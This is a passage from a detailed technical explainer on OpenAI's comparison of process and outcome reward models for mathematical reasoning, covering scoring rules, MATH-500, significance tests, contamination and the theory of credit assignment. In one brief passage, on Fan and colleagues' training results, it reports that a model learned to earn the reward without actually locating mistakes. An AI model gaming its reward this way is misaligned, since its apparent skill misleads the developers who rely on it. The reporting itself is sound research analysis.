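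The Qwen team reached a related conclusion. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, argue that a PRM trained on Monte Carlo labels should be scored by its last step alone. The last estimate already draws on the whole solution, whereas the estimates at different steps depend on one another and so shouldn't be multiplied. The team trained the same 7-billion-parameter model on PRM800K and on Math-Shepherd, a public set of about 440,000 solutions with Monte Carlo labels. Each PRM then chose from eight solutions per problem on seven benchmarks, first with a small generator and then with a large one. These are the average accuracies:

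| Training labels | Generator | Last step | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human (PRM800K) | 7 billion parameters | 64.7% | 64.9% | 65.6% |
| Monte Carlo (Math-Shepherd) | 7 billion parameters | 65.4% | 64.3% | 64.9% |
| Human (PRM800K) | 72 billion parameters | 68.6% | 69.4% | 69.2% |
| Monte Carlo (Math-Shepherd) | 72 billion parameters | 69.3% | 69.5% | 69.4% |

With the small generator, scoring a solution by its last step works best for the PRM trained on Monte Carlo labels and worst for the one trained on human labels, as Zhang and colleagues predicted. With the large generator, last-step scoring no longer leads on average for the Monte Carlo PRM, mainly because of a poor result on one benchmark of general science questions. It still leads on MATH, with 89.6% to the product's 88.5%. The PRM trained on human labels behaves much like OpenAI's, in that its results on MATH under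 the three rules differ by at most 0.6 percentage points with either generator.

The rules can also agree because a PRM is working much like an ORM, which is less reassuring. Zhang and colleagues found that four publicly available PRMs gave their lowest score to the final step, which usually states the answer, in more than 40% of solutions. For those solutions, the minimum is the last-step score.

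Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi (2025), in *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs*, compared six rules across 23 sets of mathematics problems. They used Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, a PRM released by Zhang and colleagues, to choose from eight solutions to each problem.

| Rule | Mean accuracy | p-value against last step |
|---|---|---|
| Last step | 72.7% | – |
| Minimum | 72.2% | 0.711 |
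| Arithmetic mean | 72.1% | 0.444 |
| Product | 72.0% | 0.408 |
| Maximum | 68.8% | below 0.001 |
| Sum | 67.6% | below 0.001 |

The differences among the top four could easily be chance. Their order also depends on the problems. For the same PRM, Zhang and colleagues found that the product beat the last step by 1.5 percentage points on their seven benchmarks. The sum and the maximum are clearly worse, and both fall below majority voting's 71.4%. The sum does badly because every extra step adds to it, so it favours long solutions regardless of quality.

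The maximum's poor result does not necessarily contradict Wang and colleagues, because the labels were different. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B was trained on hard labels, and only on solutions where a second language model, checking each step, located the mistake in the same place. Its scores should therefore be closer to human judgements of each step than to forecasts of success. *The Bidirectional Process Reward Model* (2025) also reports poor results for the maximum and good ones for the arithmetic mean and the minimum. The mean did slightly better, but the minimum became the default because a single error invalidates a proof.

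## The large comparison: picking one of up to 1,860 GPT-4 solutions

OpenAI tested the two large reward models on 500 MATH problems that it had kept out of their training. The large generator wrote 1,860 solutions to each problem, 930,000 in all. OpenAI discarded any solution that had not reached an answer within 1,024 tokens, so some problems have fewer candidates. Each reward model picked one of the remaining solutions, and a majority vote over the same solutions served as the baseline. Lightman and colleagues report these results:

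| Method | Share solved | Problems out of 500 |
|---|---|---|
| PRM, best-of-1,860 | 78.2% | 391 |
| ORM, best-of-1,860 | 72.4% | 362 |
| Majority voting | 69.6% | 348 |

Most of the performance comes from the generator, since a plain vote over its solutions already solves 348 problems. The ORM solves 14 more than the vote, and the PRM solves 43 more. The PRM fails on 109 problems, about a fifth fewer than the ORM's 138.

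Lightman and colleagues also tried reward-weighted voting, hoping to combine the strengths of the PRM and the vote, but it made no noticeable difference. The PRM led at every number of candidates they plotted, and its lead grew with that number, for reasons explained in a later section.

OpenAI used the step labels to train the PRM, not the generator. It announced that it had trained a model to a new state of the art in mathematical problem solving by rewarding each correct step, which a reader could take to mean that the rewards had made GPT-4 better at writing solutions.

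### Why the test has only 500 problems

OpenAI tested on 500 of MATH's 5,000 test problems. As the project grew, labellers began to rate several solutions to the same training problem. Lightman and colleagues worried that the reward models would overfit to the peculiarities of the 7,500 training problems instead of learning to recognise mistakes in general, so they moved the other 4,500 test problems into the training set. With 12,000 problems, PRM800K has about six labelled solutions per problem instead of the ten it would have had with 7,500. They did not test whether this was necessary, and they left the question of how many different problems a reward model needs to later work.

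OpenAI picked the remaining 500 problems uniformly at random, and they have much the same mix of subjects and difficulty levels as the full test set. However, a score on 500 problems is about three times as uncertain as a score on 5,000. The unusual split also means that any model trained on PRM800K has been trained on most of the standard test set.

That is probably one reason the 500 problems became a separate benchmark, called MATH-500. Another is that a short test is cheap to run. OpenAI switched from the full test set to MATH-500 for o1 and later models, according to *simple evals*, the library it used for its published scores. In January 2026 the top score on Vals AI's *MATH 500*, which may use a different sample of 500 MATH problems, was 96.4%. Vals AI no longer runs the test on new models because it has become too easy.

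### How certain the lead is

A different random draw of 500 problems would have given somewhat different scores. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends reporting a standard error for this. If a method solves a share $p$ of $n$ problems, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

The standard error is 1.8 percentage points for the PRM and 2.0 for the ORM. The 95% confidence interval, about two standard errors each way, is 74.6% to 81.8% for the PRM and 68.5% to 76.3% for the ORM. The overlap between these intervals doesn't settle whether the PRM is better, because both reward models were tested on the same problems, and a sample with unusually many hard ones would have lowered both scores together.

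Miller therefore recommends comparing two models problem by problem. Problems that both reward models solve, or that both fail, don't separate them. What matters is the problems they split, where exactly one of the two picks a correct answer. Let $b$ be the number that only the PRM solves and $c$ the number that only the ORM solves. A standard test for this situation, McNemar's test, computes

$$z = \frac{b-c}{\sqrt{b+c}}.$$

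If the two were equally good, $z$ would be above 1.96 or below −1.96 only about 5% of the time. The lead $b - c$ is 391 − 362 = 29 problems. The published scores don't reveal $b + c$, but they do limit it. The two reward models split the most problems if they never fail on the same one, which gives 109 + 138 = 247. The table shows how the result depends on this number:

| Problems split | Only PRM right | Only ORM right | $z$ | Two-sided p-value |
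|---|---|---|---|---|
| 247 (the maximum) | 138 | 109 | 1.8 | 0.07 |
| 187 (if failures were unrelated) | 108 | 79 | 2.1 | 0.03 |
| 101 | 65 | 36 | 2.9 | 0.004 |
| 61 | 45 | 16 | 3.7 | 0.0002 |

In the worst case, the lead falls just short of the usual significance threshold. It passes if the reward models split 218 problems or fewer, meaning that one picks a right solution and the other a wrong one. The true number is very likely well below 218. Miller expects even unrelated models to agree to some extent on which questions are hard, and these two reward models come from the same base model and choose from the same solutions. Both will nearly always succeed on a problem where almost every candidate is right, and both must fail if no candidate is right. OpenAI released the scored solutions, so anyone can count the split problems.

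By the same calculation, the PRM's lead of 43 problems over majority voting is clear, with a $z$ of at least 2.7 no matter how much their failures overlap. The ORM's lead of 14 would be clear only if there were at most 50 problems that either the ORM or majority voting got right and the other got wrong, so it is uncertain whether the ORM was any better than the vote.

Lightman and colleagues drew the shaded bands around the curves in the paper's chart by measuring how much the score varied across many random subsets of the 1,860 solutions. The bands show how much the score depends on which candidates the generator happens to write for these 500 problems. They don't show how much it depends on the choice of problems, which is the larger worry here. The bands also stop at 1,000 candidates. The headline scores have no band because they use all 1,860 solutions, which leaves only one possible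 subset.

Two other sources of uncertainty are harder to quantify. OpenAI chose the PRM's scoring rule using these same problems, which slightly inflates its score. The comparison also includes only one large PRM and one large ORM. Retraining either with the data in a different order might have changed its score, and the large experiment doesn't show by how much.

### Two reward models with different training sets

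Even if the PRM is certainly better than the ORM, it doesn't follow that process supervision is the reason. The two models learned from different solutions:

| | ORM | PRM |
|---|---|---|
| Solutions | 100 per problem | About 75,000 in all |
| How OpenAI chose them | At random from the generator's output | Mostly wrong solutions that an earlier PRM scored highly |
| Source of the labels | Usually the automatic grader | Human labellers |
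| Labels per solution | One | Almost 11 on average |

If OpenAI sampled 100 solutions for each of the 12,000 training problems, the ORM was trained on 1.2 million solutions, 16 times as many as the PRM. Lightman and colleagues describe the ORM's training set as an order of magnitude larger than the PRM's. The two sets have no solutions in common.

Lightman and colleagues rejected the obvious remedy, which was to train the ORM on the solutions in PRM800K with one label for each, because the selection had filled the dataset with wrong answers. Only 14.2% of the solutions end correctly. The ORM might also have learned to treat a plausible argument as a sign of a wrong answer, because OpenAI had picked most of the wrong solutions after a PRM had scored them highly. The PRM has this problem to a lesser degree because its labels describe steps, and 73.1% of the labelled steps are correct.

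As a compromise, OpenAI trained the ORM on the PRM800K solutions together with randomly sampled ones, but this did not improve it. The result is some evidence that the PRM's advantage doesn't come just from training on better-chosen solutions. But Lightman and colleagues give no scores for this experiment and don't say how large each part of the mixture was. If they added 75,000 selected solutions to 1.2 million random ones, the selected ones would make up only 6% of the total and would probably change little. If they used fewer random solutions, a large share of the mixture would still have been plausible wrong answers that could mislead the ORM.

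Each reward model's training set had advantages. The ORM trained on far more solutions, which came from the same distribution as those it ranked in the test. The PRM trained on solutions that OpenAI had selected to expose its weaknesses, and its labels came from people who could mark down a correct answer reached by faulty reasoning. Lightman and colleagues acknowledge that the large comparison can't separate the effect of labelling steps from the effects of selecting the solutions and using human judgement. They present each reward model as their best attempt with its kind of supervision. To separate the effects, they ran a smaller comparison in which they trained the reward models on identical solutions.

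In practical terms, the large comparison does show that OpenAI could get a better reward model by paying for step labels, even though it already had free outcome labels. But the step labels were expensive. In the record about 20!, each rating took the labeller about 40 seconds. At that speed, 800,000 ratings would take nearly 9,000 hours, although one record is a shaky basis for such an estimate. The failed mixture and the ORM's already large training set suggest that OpenAI could not easily have closed the gap with more of the same outcome data, but it didn't publish an experiment on how the large ORM improves with data.

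### Recent exam questions

OpenAI also tried the reward models on questions from outside MATH. Lightman and colleagues took them from the most recent Advanced Placement (AP) exams in calculus, chemistry and physics, which American high-school students take for university credit, and from the AMC 10 and AMC 12 contests. The generator wrote 100 solutions to each question. These are the shares of questions solved:

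| Exam | Questions | PRM | ORM | Majority voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP Calculus | 45 | 86.7% | 68.9% | 80.0% |
| AP Chemistry | 60 | 80.0% | 68.9% | 71.7% |
| AP Physics | 45 | 86.7% | 77.8% | 82.2% |
| AMC 10 and 12 | 84 | 53.2% | 49.1% | 32.8% |
| All | 234 | 72.9% | 63.8% | 61.3% |

The paper's text gives the total as 224 questions, but the four rows add up to 234, and the overall percentages work out only with 234. The ORM's chemistry score, printed as 68.9%, is probably a misprint for 70.0%, or 42 of 60 questions. The printed score doesn't correspond to a whole number of questions, is the same as the calculus score, and would make the ORM's overall result 63.5% instead of 63.8%. Four full AMC papers have 100 questions, but the count here is lower, probably because the AMC 10 and AMC 12 share some questions. In November 2024, for example, the four papers had 78 different questions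 between them, according to the *Phi-4 Technical Report* (2024), which describes a language model tested on them.

The PRM still ranks first on every exam, and it leads the ORM by 9.1 percentage points overall, compared with 5.8 on MATH.

The ORM's results are more surprising. It scores below majority voting on all three AP exams and beats it overall only because of a 16-point lead on the AMC. This fits how the two methods work. The AP questions are easier for the generator, and when most of the 100 solutions agree on the right answer, majority voting selects it. Best-of-100 submits only the solution the ORM scores highest, so overrating one wrong solution can lose the question. On the AMC, the right answer is usually in the minority, so even an unreliable reward model can improve on majority voting.

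Unfamiliar material may also have hurt the ORM. Both reward models trained on solutions to MATH problems, some of which come from earlier AMC contests, but MATH contains no chemistry or physics. If the ORM's chemistry score is 70.0%, the PRM solves 18 more of the 150 AP questions than the ORM, a lead of 12 points, compared with only 4 points on the AMC. Perhaps a model that has learned to check individual steps does better on a new subject than one that has learned what correct MATH solutions look like as a whole. But the PRM's lead is largest on AP Calculus, the AP subject closest to MATH, and that doesn't fit this explanation well.

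The individual exams are too small to support firm conclusions. A score on 45 questions has a standard error of about 5 to 7 points, and the ORM trails majority voting by only eight AP questions in total, which could be chance. The overall comparison is about as certain as the one on MATH. The PRM leads the ORM by about 21 questions, and exactly one of the two is right on at most 148, so $z$ is at least 1.8.

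The exams are still valuable as a second test on different questions. Across the exams and the MATH problems together, the PRM leads by about 50 problems out of 734, and one reward model is right and the other wrong on at most 395. That gives a $z$ of about 2.5 even in the worst case for both tests, so an unlucky choice of problems probably doesn't explain the ORM's lower scores. Pooling doesn't resolve the other doubts, because both tests compare the same two reward models, with the same mismatched training sets.

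### Whether the models had seen the test problems

The exams were also a check on contamination. If the MATH test problems were in GPT-4's pretraining data, its scores would partly reflect memorization. Lightman and colleagues think some of the problems probably were, because people discuss them on several websites. The search of MathMix may also have missed reworded copies.

MATH's own test and training sets also overlap. *Augmenting Math Word Problems via Iterative Question Composing* (2024) reports 168 matches between their solutions, each 30 words or symbols long. If these are spread evenly, about 17 involve OpenAI's 500 problems. Moving 4,500 test problems into training could have added more. Different problems can produce matches of this length. Of 44 similar matches checked between the test set and the study's own synthetic data, 43 were intermediate steps shared by different problems.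 GPT-4 may have learned the training set well, since a contamination report on Hugging Face, *Added Contamination Evidence from GPT4 Tech Report using String matching on GPT-4*, lists MATH's training problems as part of its pretraining data.

GPT-4 seems to have memorised solutions in at least one other field, programming. *GPT-4 and professional benchmarks*, a critique of OpenAI's exam results, cites a test on easy Codeforces problems. GPT-4 solved all ten from before 2021 and none of ten recent ones. MATH came out in 2021, before GPT-4's training data ended that September.

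Lightman and colleagues argue that contamination should not change their conclusions. They saw no clear signs of memorised solutions when they read the generator's output, though they concede that this check would miss subtler forms of memorisation. They also point out that the PRM often finds correct solutions to problems that the generator solves only a few per cent of the time. A generator that remembered the answer would presumably give it more often. This is a good argument about those problems, but it does little to rule out memorisation on problems with high pass rates, which could result from either memory or skill.

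Automatic tests for memorisation are also hard to interpret. A common one gives a model the first part of a problem and checks whether it can complete the text exactly. *How Much Is Left Matters* (2026) cites a result that Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open model from Alibaba, reproduced 54.6% of MATH-500 problems from their first 60%, but almost none of the problems that appeared after its training. The paper then shows that such tests can produce both false positives and false negatives. Given the first 80% of recent contest problems, models completed 8.6% of them exactly, often because little was left to guess. Models fine-tuned from the Qwen models showed almost no such recall, although the original models had probably seen the problems. So even if the large generator had passed such a test, that would not have shown that its training data was free of the test problems.

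Contamination should affect the PRM, the ORM and the vote about equally, because all three choose from the same candidates and so benefit when the generator has memorised an answer. The reward models could gain something extra over the vote, since they also come from GPT-4 and might recognise a familiar answer even when the generator seldom writes it. This might help the ORM more than the PRM, because the ORM gives its score right after the final answer, while most of the PRM's step scores come before it. And if memorisation makes a problem easy enough for both reward models to get right, that problem can't show a difference between them. Contamination is therefore more likely to have hidden part of the PRM's lead than to have created it, although nobody can be sure without knowing which problems were in GPT-4's training data.

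The exam results support the same conclusion, because the exams were released after OpenAI had compiled the pretraining data. Lightman and colleagues call these questions "guaranteed to be uncontaminated", which is a little too strong. They don't say whether the exams were also newer than MathMix, which the models trained on later, and new exams can repeat old questions. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes tests on many of the same kinds of exam, using either the latest official papers or practice exams from 2022–23 study books. It still reports that a minority of the questions appeared in GPT-4's training data. The two studies may not have used the same exams.

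On the AMC, at least, GPT-4 showed little sign of having been trained on the answers. OpenAI reports that GPT-4 scored 30 out of 150 on the 2022 AMC 10, or 36 without access to the images. The contest gives 1.5 points for each of its 25 questions left blank, so an empty answer sheet would have scored 37.5.

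## The small-scale comparison with a large reward model as the labeller

Two things besides the step labels could explain why the PRM won the large comparison. The two reward models were trained on different solutions, and the ORM's training labels came from answer checking, which marked spurious solutions as correct. OpenAI needed several kinds of label on the same solutions, for datasets of many sizes, to rule out both explanations. Human labelling would have been too expensive. Two hundred solutions to each of the 12,000 training problems would make 2.4 million, 32 times as many as in PRM800K.

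Lightman and colleagues replaced the human labellers with PRM_large, the PRM they had trained on PRM800K, and used its labels to train small-scale reward models.

### Three kinds of label

The small generator wrote between 1 and 200 solutions to each problem. OpenAI then labelled every solution in three ways:

- **Step labels from PRM_large.** These stop at the first step that PRM_large marks as wrong, as the human labels did.
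- **One label from PRM_large for the whole solution.** The label is "correct" if PRM_large marks no step as wrong, and "incorrect" otherwise.
- **One label from answer checking.** The label is "correct" if the final answer matches the reference.

The first kind of label trained small PRMs, and the other two trained small ORMs.

PRM_large outputs probabilities, so Lightman and colleagues counted a step as wrong if the model assigned "negative" a probability above 20%. They call this threshold arbitrary, but they set it low because PRM_large is slightly biased towards positive labels. Steps it rates as 30% likely to be negative are probably wrong more than 30% of the time. A cut-off of 50% would have missed more mistakes.

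Solution E to the marble problem, with its lucky extra marble, shows how the labels differ. Suppose PRM_large gives these probabilities (invented, like the solution):

| Step of solution E | Probability of "negative" | Step label |
|---|---|---|
| Tom has six marbles | 2% | Correct |
| One more makes 7 | 35% | Incorrect |
| So there are 7 groups | 40% | None |

The small PRM trains on the step labels "correct, incorrect". E is labelled incorrect for the ORM that gets its labels from PRM_large, and correct for the ORM that relies on answer checking. With a cut-off of 50%, PRM_large would have labelled the whole solution correct.

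The whole-solution label works like the minimum rule for combining step scores, with a threshold of 0.80. A solution with twenty steps passes even if each has a 10% chance of being negative, although the product of its step scores would be only 0.12. Longer solutions are also more likely to be wrongly rejected. If PRM_large wrongly flagged 1% of sound steps, it would reject about 12% of sound solutions with 13 steps. Lightman and colleagues give results for only one threshold, so it's unclear how much the choice of threshold affects the results.

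These labels are simpler than the human ones because they have no neutral rating and don't cover alternative versions of a faulty step. The two kinds of label from PRM_large therefore differ only in that the step labels also show where the first mistake is. In this respect, the small experiment matches OpenAI's argument about the information in each kind of label better than the large one did.

### The PRM wins at every dataset size

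Each reward model chose from 500 solutions per test problem. Lightman and colleagues repeated the training with three random seeds and plotted the mean and standard deviation. The PRM beat both ORMs at every dataset size from 1 to 200 solutions per problem. (The same chart has a fourth curve for a PRM trained on specially selected solutions.)

The team then took the best reward model of each kind, trained on 200 solutions per problem, and varied the number of candidate solutions it chose from. The PRM again performed best. The ORM trained on labels from PRM_large came second, clearly ahead of the ORM trained on labels from answer checking.

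The paper shows these results only as curves, so any figures are approximate. The vertical axis for the best-of-500 results runs from about 25% to 60%. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023), a survey of ways to improve trained models, puts the small ORM at about 52% and the PRM about 8 points higher. It does not specify which of the two ORMs the 52% refers to.

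An 8-point gap on 500 test problems is 40 problems. If the two reward models' failures were unrelated, McNemar's test would give a $z$ of about 2.5, so the gap is unlikely to come from a lucky choice of problems. The three seeds also make it less likely that the PRM scored higher because of one lucky training run, a possibility the large comparison couldn't rule out.

The survey also estimates how much extra pretraining would match the PRM's 8-point lead. The large ORM had about 200 times as much pretraining computation as the small one and scored about 20 points higher. If accuracy rises in proportion to the logarithm of computation, an 8-point gain requires $200^{8/20} \approx 8$ times as much computation. This estimate is very rough because it fits a line to two points, and the two ORMs also differed in their training data and the number of candidates.

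The small-scale charts show that step labels produced the best of the three reward models. They have no curve for majority voting, so they don't show whether either small ORM outperformed it.

### Why PRM_large gives better outcome labels than answer checking

The ORM trained on final answers did worse than the ORM trained on PRM_large's scores for whole solutions, even though the test grades solutions by their final answers. Lightman and colleagues attribute this to spurious solutions, which reach the right answer through faulty reasoning and to which PRM_large can give low scores.

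Spurious solutions cause the most harm on hard problems. Suppose 5% of the solutions to a problem are sound and another 3% reach the right answer by luck. Answer checking labels all 8% "correct", so three in eight of its positive labels are on unsound solutions. An ORM that learns to score such solutions highly will often choose wrong answers on other problems, where the same kind of reasoning doesn't happen to produce the right answer.

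The frequency of spurious solutions is harder to estimate. Annotators found flawed reasoning in 11.4% of the correct answers that DeepMind's fine-tuned model reached by majority vote on GSM8K. Uesato and colleagues had expected such cases to be rare in mathematics, because a wrong step seldom leads to the right answer. Some of the flaws are trivial. For example, another DeepMind model correctly calculated that a man who uses six face masks a day uses 12 in two days, but it justified multiplying by 2 by saying "there are 2 days in a day". MATH may have more serious cases, since many of its answers are small whole numbers that a bad argument can reach by chance.

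PRM_large could also have helped in other ways. It may accept correct solutions that the automatic grader rejects because of the answer's format. Its labels also depend only on the text of the problem and solution, so another language model can learn to predict them. The grader's labels depend partly on whether flawed reasoning happens to reach the right answer, which may not be clear from the text. The experiment doesn't separate these effects from the effect of spurious solutions.

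### Which ORM is the fair baseline

Lightman and colleagues consider the ORM with labels from PRM_large the more relevant baseline, but they invite readers to decide. They argue that MATH probably exaggerates the problem of spurious solutions, and that labels from PRM_large better represent outcome supervision in fields where a wrong argument rarely gets the right result. This baseline is also stronger, so using it makes the PRM's lead smaller.

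The case for answer checking is that it is what people usually mean by outcome supervision and needs only an answer key. PRM_large, by contrast, learned from 800,000 human step labels and judges a whole solution by checking each step, so an ORM trained on its labels has benefited indirectly from process supervision.

Which ORM is the better baseline depends on the question. The ORM trained on outcome labels from PRM_large is better for testing whether it helps to know where the mistake is, because both reward models then learn from the same labeller. The ORM trained by answer checking is more useful to a developer who has an answer key and is deciding whether to pay for step labels. The PRM outperformed both, so the choice of baseline affects only the size of its lead.

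### The credit-assignment explanation

The PRM did better than the ORM even when the same large reward model labelled the same solutions for both. Lightman and colleagues attribute this to credit assignment, the task of working out where a failed solution went wrong.

An ORM can learn something about where mistakes occur by comparing solutions. In the marble example, the step "Two different colours make 6 groups" appears in both solution A, which is correct, and solution B, which is incorrect. This suggests that the step is fine and that B goes wrong somewhere else. But such evidence is weak when solutions are long. If a first step is sound and each of the next twelve has a 90% chance of being right, the solution still fails 72% of the time, so the sound first step appears mostly in solutions labelled "incorrect".

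If this explanation is right, models trained on outcomes should be bad at finding mistakes, especially in hard problems. On GSM8K, however, DeepMind's ORM matched the human step labels 85% of the time and the outcome labels only 77%. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a correct step is easier for the model than working out the final answer internally.

On harder problems, the evidence fits the explanation better. Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*, tested many models on ProcessBench, where a model must find the first wrong step in a solution or recognise that there is none. These are some of the scores (out of 100) on its grade-school and competition problems:

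| Model | Training labels | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoPSV | Outcomes | 63.6 | 48.4 |
| ImplicitPRM | Outcomes | 56.8 | 44.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained on PRM800K | Human step labels | 68.2 | 62.6 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct, writing out its checks | None | 64.8 | 68.7 |
| The same model after further training | Outcomes | 84.6 | 82.6 |

AutoPSV and ImplicitPRM derive step scores from outcome labels. AutoPSV trails the model trained on human labels by about 5 points on GSM8K but by 14 on MATH. A wider gap on MATH would be expected if credit assignment is harder on harder problems. The test isn't clean, though, because the two models were trained from different base models and PRM800K consists of MATH solutions.

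The last row shows that outcome labels can teach a model to find mistakes. Fan and colleagues had the model write out its reasoning, label each step and then judge the whole solution, and they rewarded it only when the final judgement was right. About 3,200 labelled solutions were enough. In the first pass through the data, the model's score rose by 13.9 points when it wrote out its reasoning, but by only 0.7 points when it gave its labels without doing so. OpenAI's ORM also gave its score without writing anything first.

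The method needs a model that can already check steps fairly well. With an older model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the final judgements kept improving, but the ability to locate mistakes peaked early and then declined. Apparently the model learned to earn the reward without locating the mistake. So credit assignment is a problem for some models trained on outcome labels, but not an inevitable one.

It's also uncertain how much finding mistakes helps a model choose solutions. The training raised another model, Qwen3-4B-Thinking, from 60.3 to 85.2 on ProcessBench. But when it chose from eight solutions per problem on five benchmarks, its average accuracy rose only from 72.8% to 73.3%, although perfect choices would have scored 78.1%.

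### Whether outcome labels must be harder to learn from

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, argue on theoretical grounds that outcome labels need not be much harder to learn from. They study a system that learns from a fixed set of past attempts, where it sees every step but only the total reward $R$ at the end. Their method looks for a function $\hat r$ that assigns a reward to each step so that the rewards add up to the observed totals:

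$$\hat r = \arg\min_{r} \sum_{\text{attempts}} \Big(\sum_{h=1}^{H} r(s_h, a_h) - R\Big)^2.$$

Here $H$ is the number of steps, $s_h$ is the state before step $h$ and $a_h$ is the step taken. The system can then treat the fitted rewards as real step labels.

The question is how wrong these rewards can be when they are used to judge a new policy $\pi$, meaning a new way of choosing steps. If $J(\pi)$ is the policy's true average reward and $J_{\hat r}(\pi)$ the estimate, then with high probability

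$$|J_{\hat r}(\pi) - J(\pi)| \lesssim H^{3/2} \sqrt{\frac{C \log(|\mathcal R|/\delta)}{n}},$$

where $n$ is the number of attempts, $|\mathcal R|$ the number of candidate reward functions and $\delta$ the chance that the bound fails. $C$ measures coverage. It is the largest ratio between how often the new policy takes some step in some state and how often the data contain it. The number of attempts needed therefore grows with a power of the number of steps, not exponentially. Jia and colleagues conclude that any gap seen in practice probably comes from the algorithms and not from the outcome labels themselves.

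The result depends on four assumptions:

- The total reward is the sum of the rewards for the individual steps.
- The true reward function is among the candidates.
- What happens next depends only on the current state, not on how the system got there.
- The data include, often enough, every state and step that the new policy is likely to reach.

Mathematical solutions don't fit the first assumption well, because one wrong step can ruin the whole argument. Emadi (2026), in *The Critical Horizon*, gives the example of a solution with 100 steps that are each 99% likely to be right. On average 99 steps are right, but the chance that all 100 are right is only 37%. Penalizing only the first mistake restores the sum, but then the state must record whether a mistake has already happened.

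The simplest way to do that is to let the state be the whole text so far. This makes coverage harder to achieve, because two solutions rarely share the same text beyond the first few steps. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that their coverage condition then essentially applies to complete solutions, which can be exponentially more demanding. Emadi argues that long chains of reasoning fall outside their result for this reason. In Emadi's model, the information the outcome carries about a step shrinks exponentially with the number of steps after it.

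Coverage is less of a problem in OpenAI's test, because the reward models were trained on solutions from the same generator they were tested on. Choosing one of 500 samples can make a solution at most 500 times as likely, however long the solution is. So coverage probably doesn't explain why the small ORMs fell behind.

But the theorem is also compatible with a large advantage for step labels, so it doesn't conflict with an experiment in which the PRM led at every size from 1 to 200 solutions per problem. To keep the error bound fixed, $n$ must grow with $H^3$, which is about 2,200 for a solution with 13 steps. This factor is an upper limit, and the real one could be far lower.

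For systems that gather their own data as they learn, the gap between outcome and step labels can be provably exponential. Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, constructed a two-step problem in which a system given only the total reward needs a number of attempts that grows exponentially with the number of reward parameters. With a reward after each step, it needs only about the square of the number of parameters. The example is artificial, but it shows that outcome labels can be much less useful than step labels, even for short tasks.

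### Reconciling the result with the 2022 study

Lightman and colleagues use the small-scale chart to explain why DeepMind's PRM and ORM nearly tied on grade-school problems. The chart suggests that a PRM trained on few labelled solutions performs about as well as an ORM trained on many, and DeepMind made roughly that comparison. It trained its ORM on 96 solutions to each of about 7,100 problems, or some 680,000 in all, more than 400 times the 1,560 it used for its PRM.

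The explanation is plausible, but it extends the trend beyond the chart's range. DeepMind's step-labelled data come to about 0.2 solutions per training problem, while OpenAI's chart starts at 1. DeepMind's PRM was also built on the finished ORM, a head start that OpenAI's small PRMs lacked.

The other possible explanation is that on GSM8K, an ORM can recognise correct steps well without step labels. Separating the two explanations would require repeating the small-scale experiment on GSM8K. The experiment already weakens a third explanation, that only very capable models benefit from process supervision, because the small models benefited too. However, their labels came from a model based on GPT-4.

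### A labeller that is itself a PRM

Part of the small PRM's lead over the small ORM could come from using PRM_large instead of people as the labeller. PRM_large scores solutions step by step, and the small PRM learns to do the same, which may be easier than compressing all of these judgements into one number, as the small ORM must. Human step labels contain slips and disagreements that might be harder for a small PRM to learn from.

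Mistakes by PRM_large affect both reward models trained on its labels, but perhaps not equally. If it correctly marks a solution as wrong but places the error at the wrong step, the ORM still gets a correct label while the PRM gets a false one. Lightman and colleagues say that a large reward model can reliably substitute for human labellers, but they don't report how often PRM_large's labels matched human labels on the small generator's solutions.

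PRM_large learned from the large generator's solutions, so it could be less accurate on the small generator's. *Math-Shepherd* (2023) reports that automatic labels on open models' own solutions produced better PRMs for MATH than PRM800K did. It attributes this partly to the larger number of labels and partly to the difference between GPT-4's solutions and those of the open models.

Lightman and colleagues describe the type of supervision as the only difference between the series. That is true of the data, but the training methods probably differed too, as they did for the large models.

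### Equal numbers of solutions at unequal prices

The chart compares reward models trained on the same number of solutions. This fairly measures what step labels add to a given dataset, but it leaves out the cost of labelling. PRM_large can produce either kind of label in one pass over the solution, whereas human step labels cost far more than checking answers against a key.

A developer with an answer key and a limited budget would therefore compare the models at different points on the chart. For the price of the step labels in PRM800K, the developer could train an ORM on 200 or more labelled solutions per problem, limited mainly by the cost of generating them. According to OpenAI's account of the DeepMind study, a little process supervision can perform about as well as a lot of outcome supervision. The small-scale experiment shows that step labels are more informative than outcome labels,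 but it doesn't show that they are worth their price when answers are easy to check.

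## Labelling the wrong answers that fool the reward model

Human step labels are expensive, so OpenAI spent most of its labelling effort on convincing wrong-answer solutions, which end in a wrong answer but get a high score from the current PRM. Using the model to choose training examples in this way is called active learning. Labelling errors that the PRM already detects is less useful. For example, if a solution contains the step 7 · 8 = 54 and the PRM already scores that step at 0.01, marking it wrong hardly changes the model.

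### Why these solutions are informative

Lightman and colleagues reason that when the PRM gives a high score to a solution with a wrong answer, it must be mistaken about at least one step. The solution score is a product of step scores, none of which is above 1, so no step can score lower than the whole solution. If a wrong solution scores 0.90, the PRM gave the faulty step at least 0.90. Checking the final answer therefore shows that the PRM has made a large error before anyone labels the steps, and the labeller only has to find it.

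Larger errors also produce larger corrections. When the PRM scores a wrong step at $p$, the training loss is $-\log(1-p)$, and its gradient with respect to the model's output logit is proportional to $p$. A wrong step scored at 0.90 therefore produces a gradient about 90 times as large as one scored at 0.01.

One mistake that fooled even the finished PRM was in a problem where Alice and Bob each have a bag with five balls, one of each of five colours. Alice moves a random ball to Bob's bag, Bob then moves a random ball to Alice's, and the task is to find the probability that the two bags end up with the same contents. Of the 5 · 6 = 30 possible exchanges, ten work, because Bob has two balls of whichever colour he received and can return either. The answer is therefore 1/3. The generator made the plausible mistake of counting only five, one for each colour. Its pass rate on this problem was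 18.5%.

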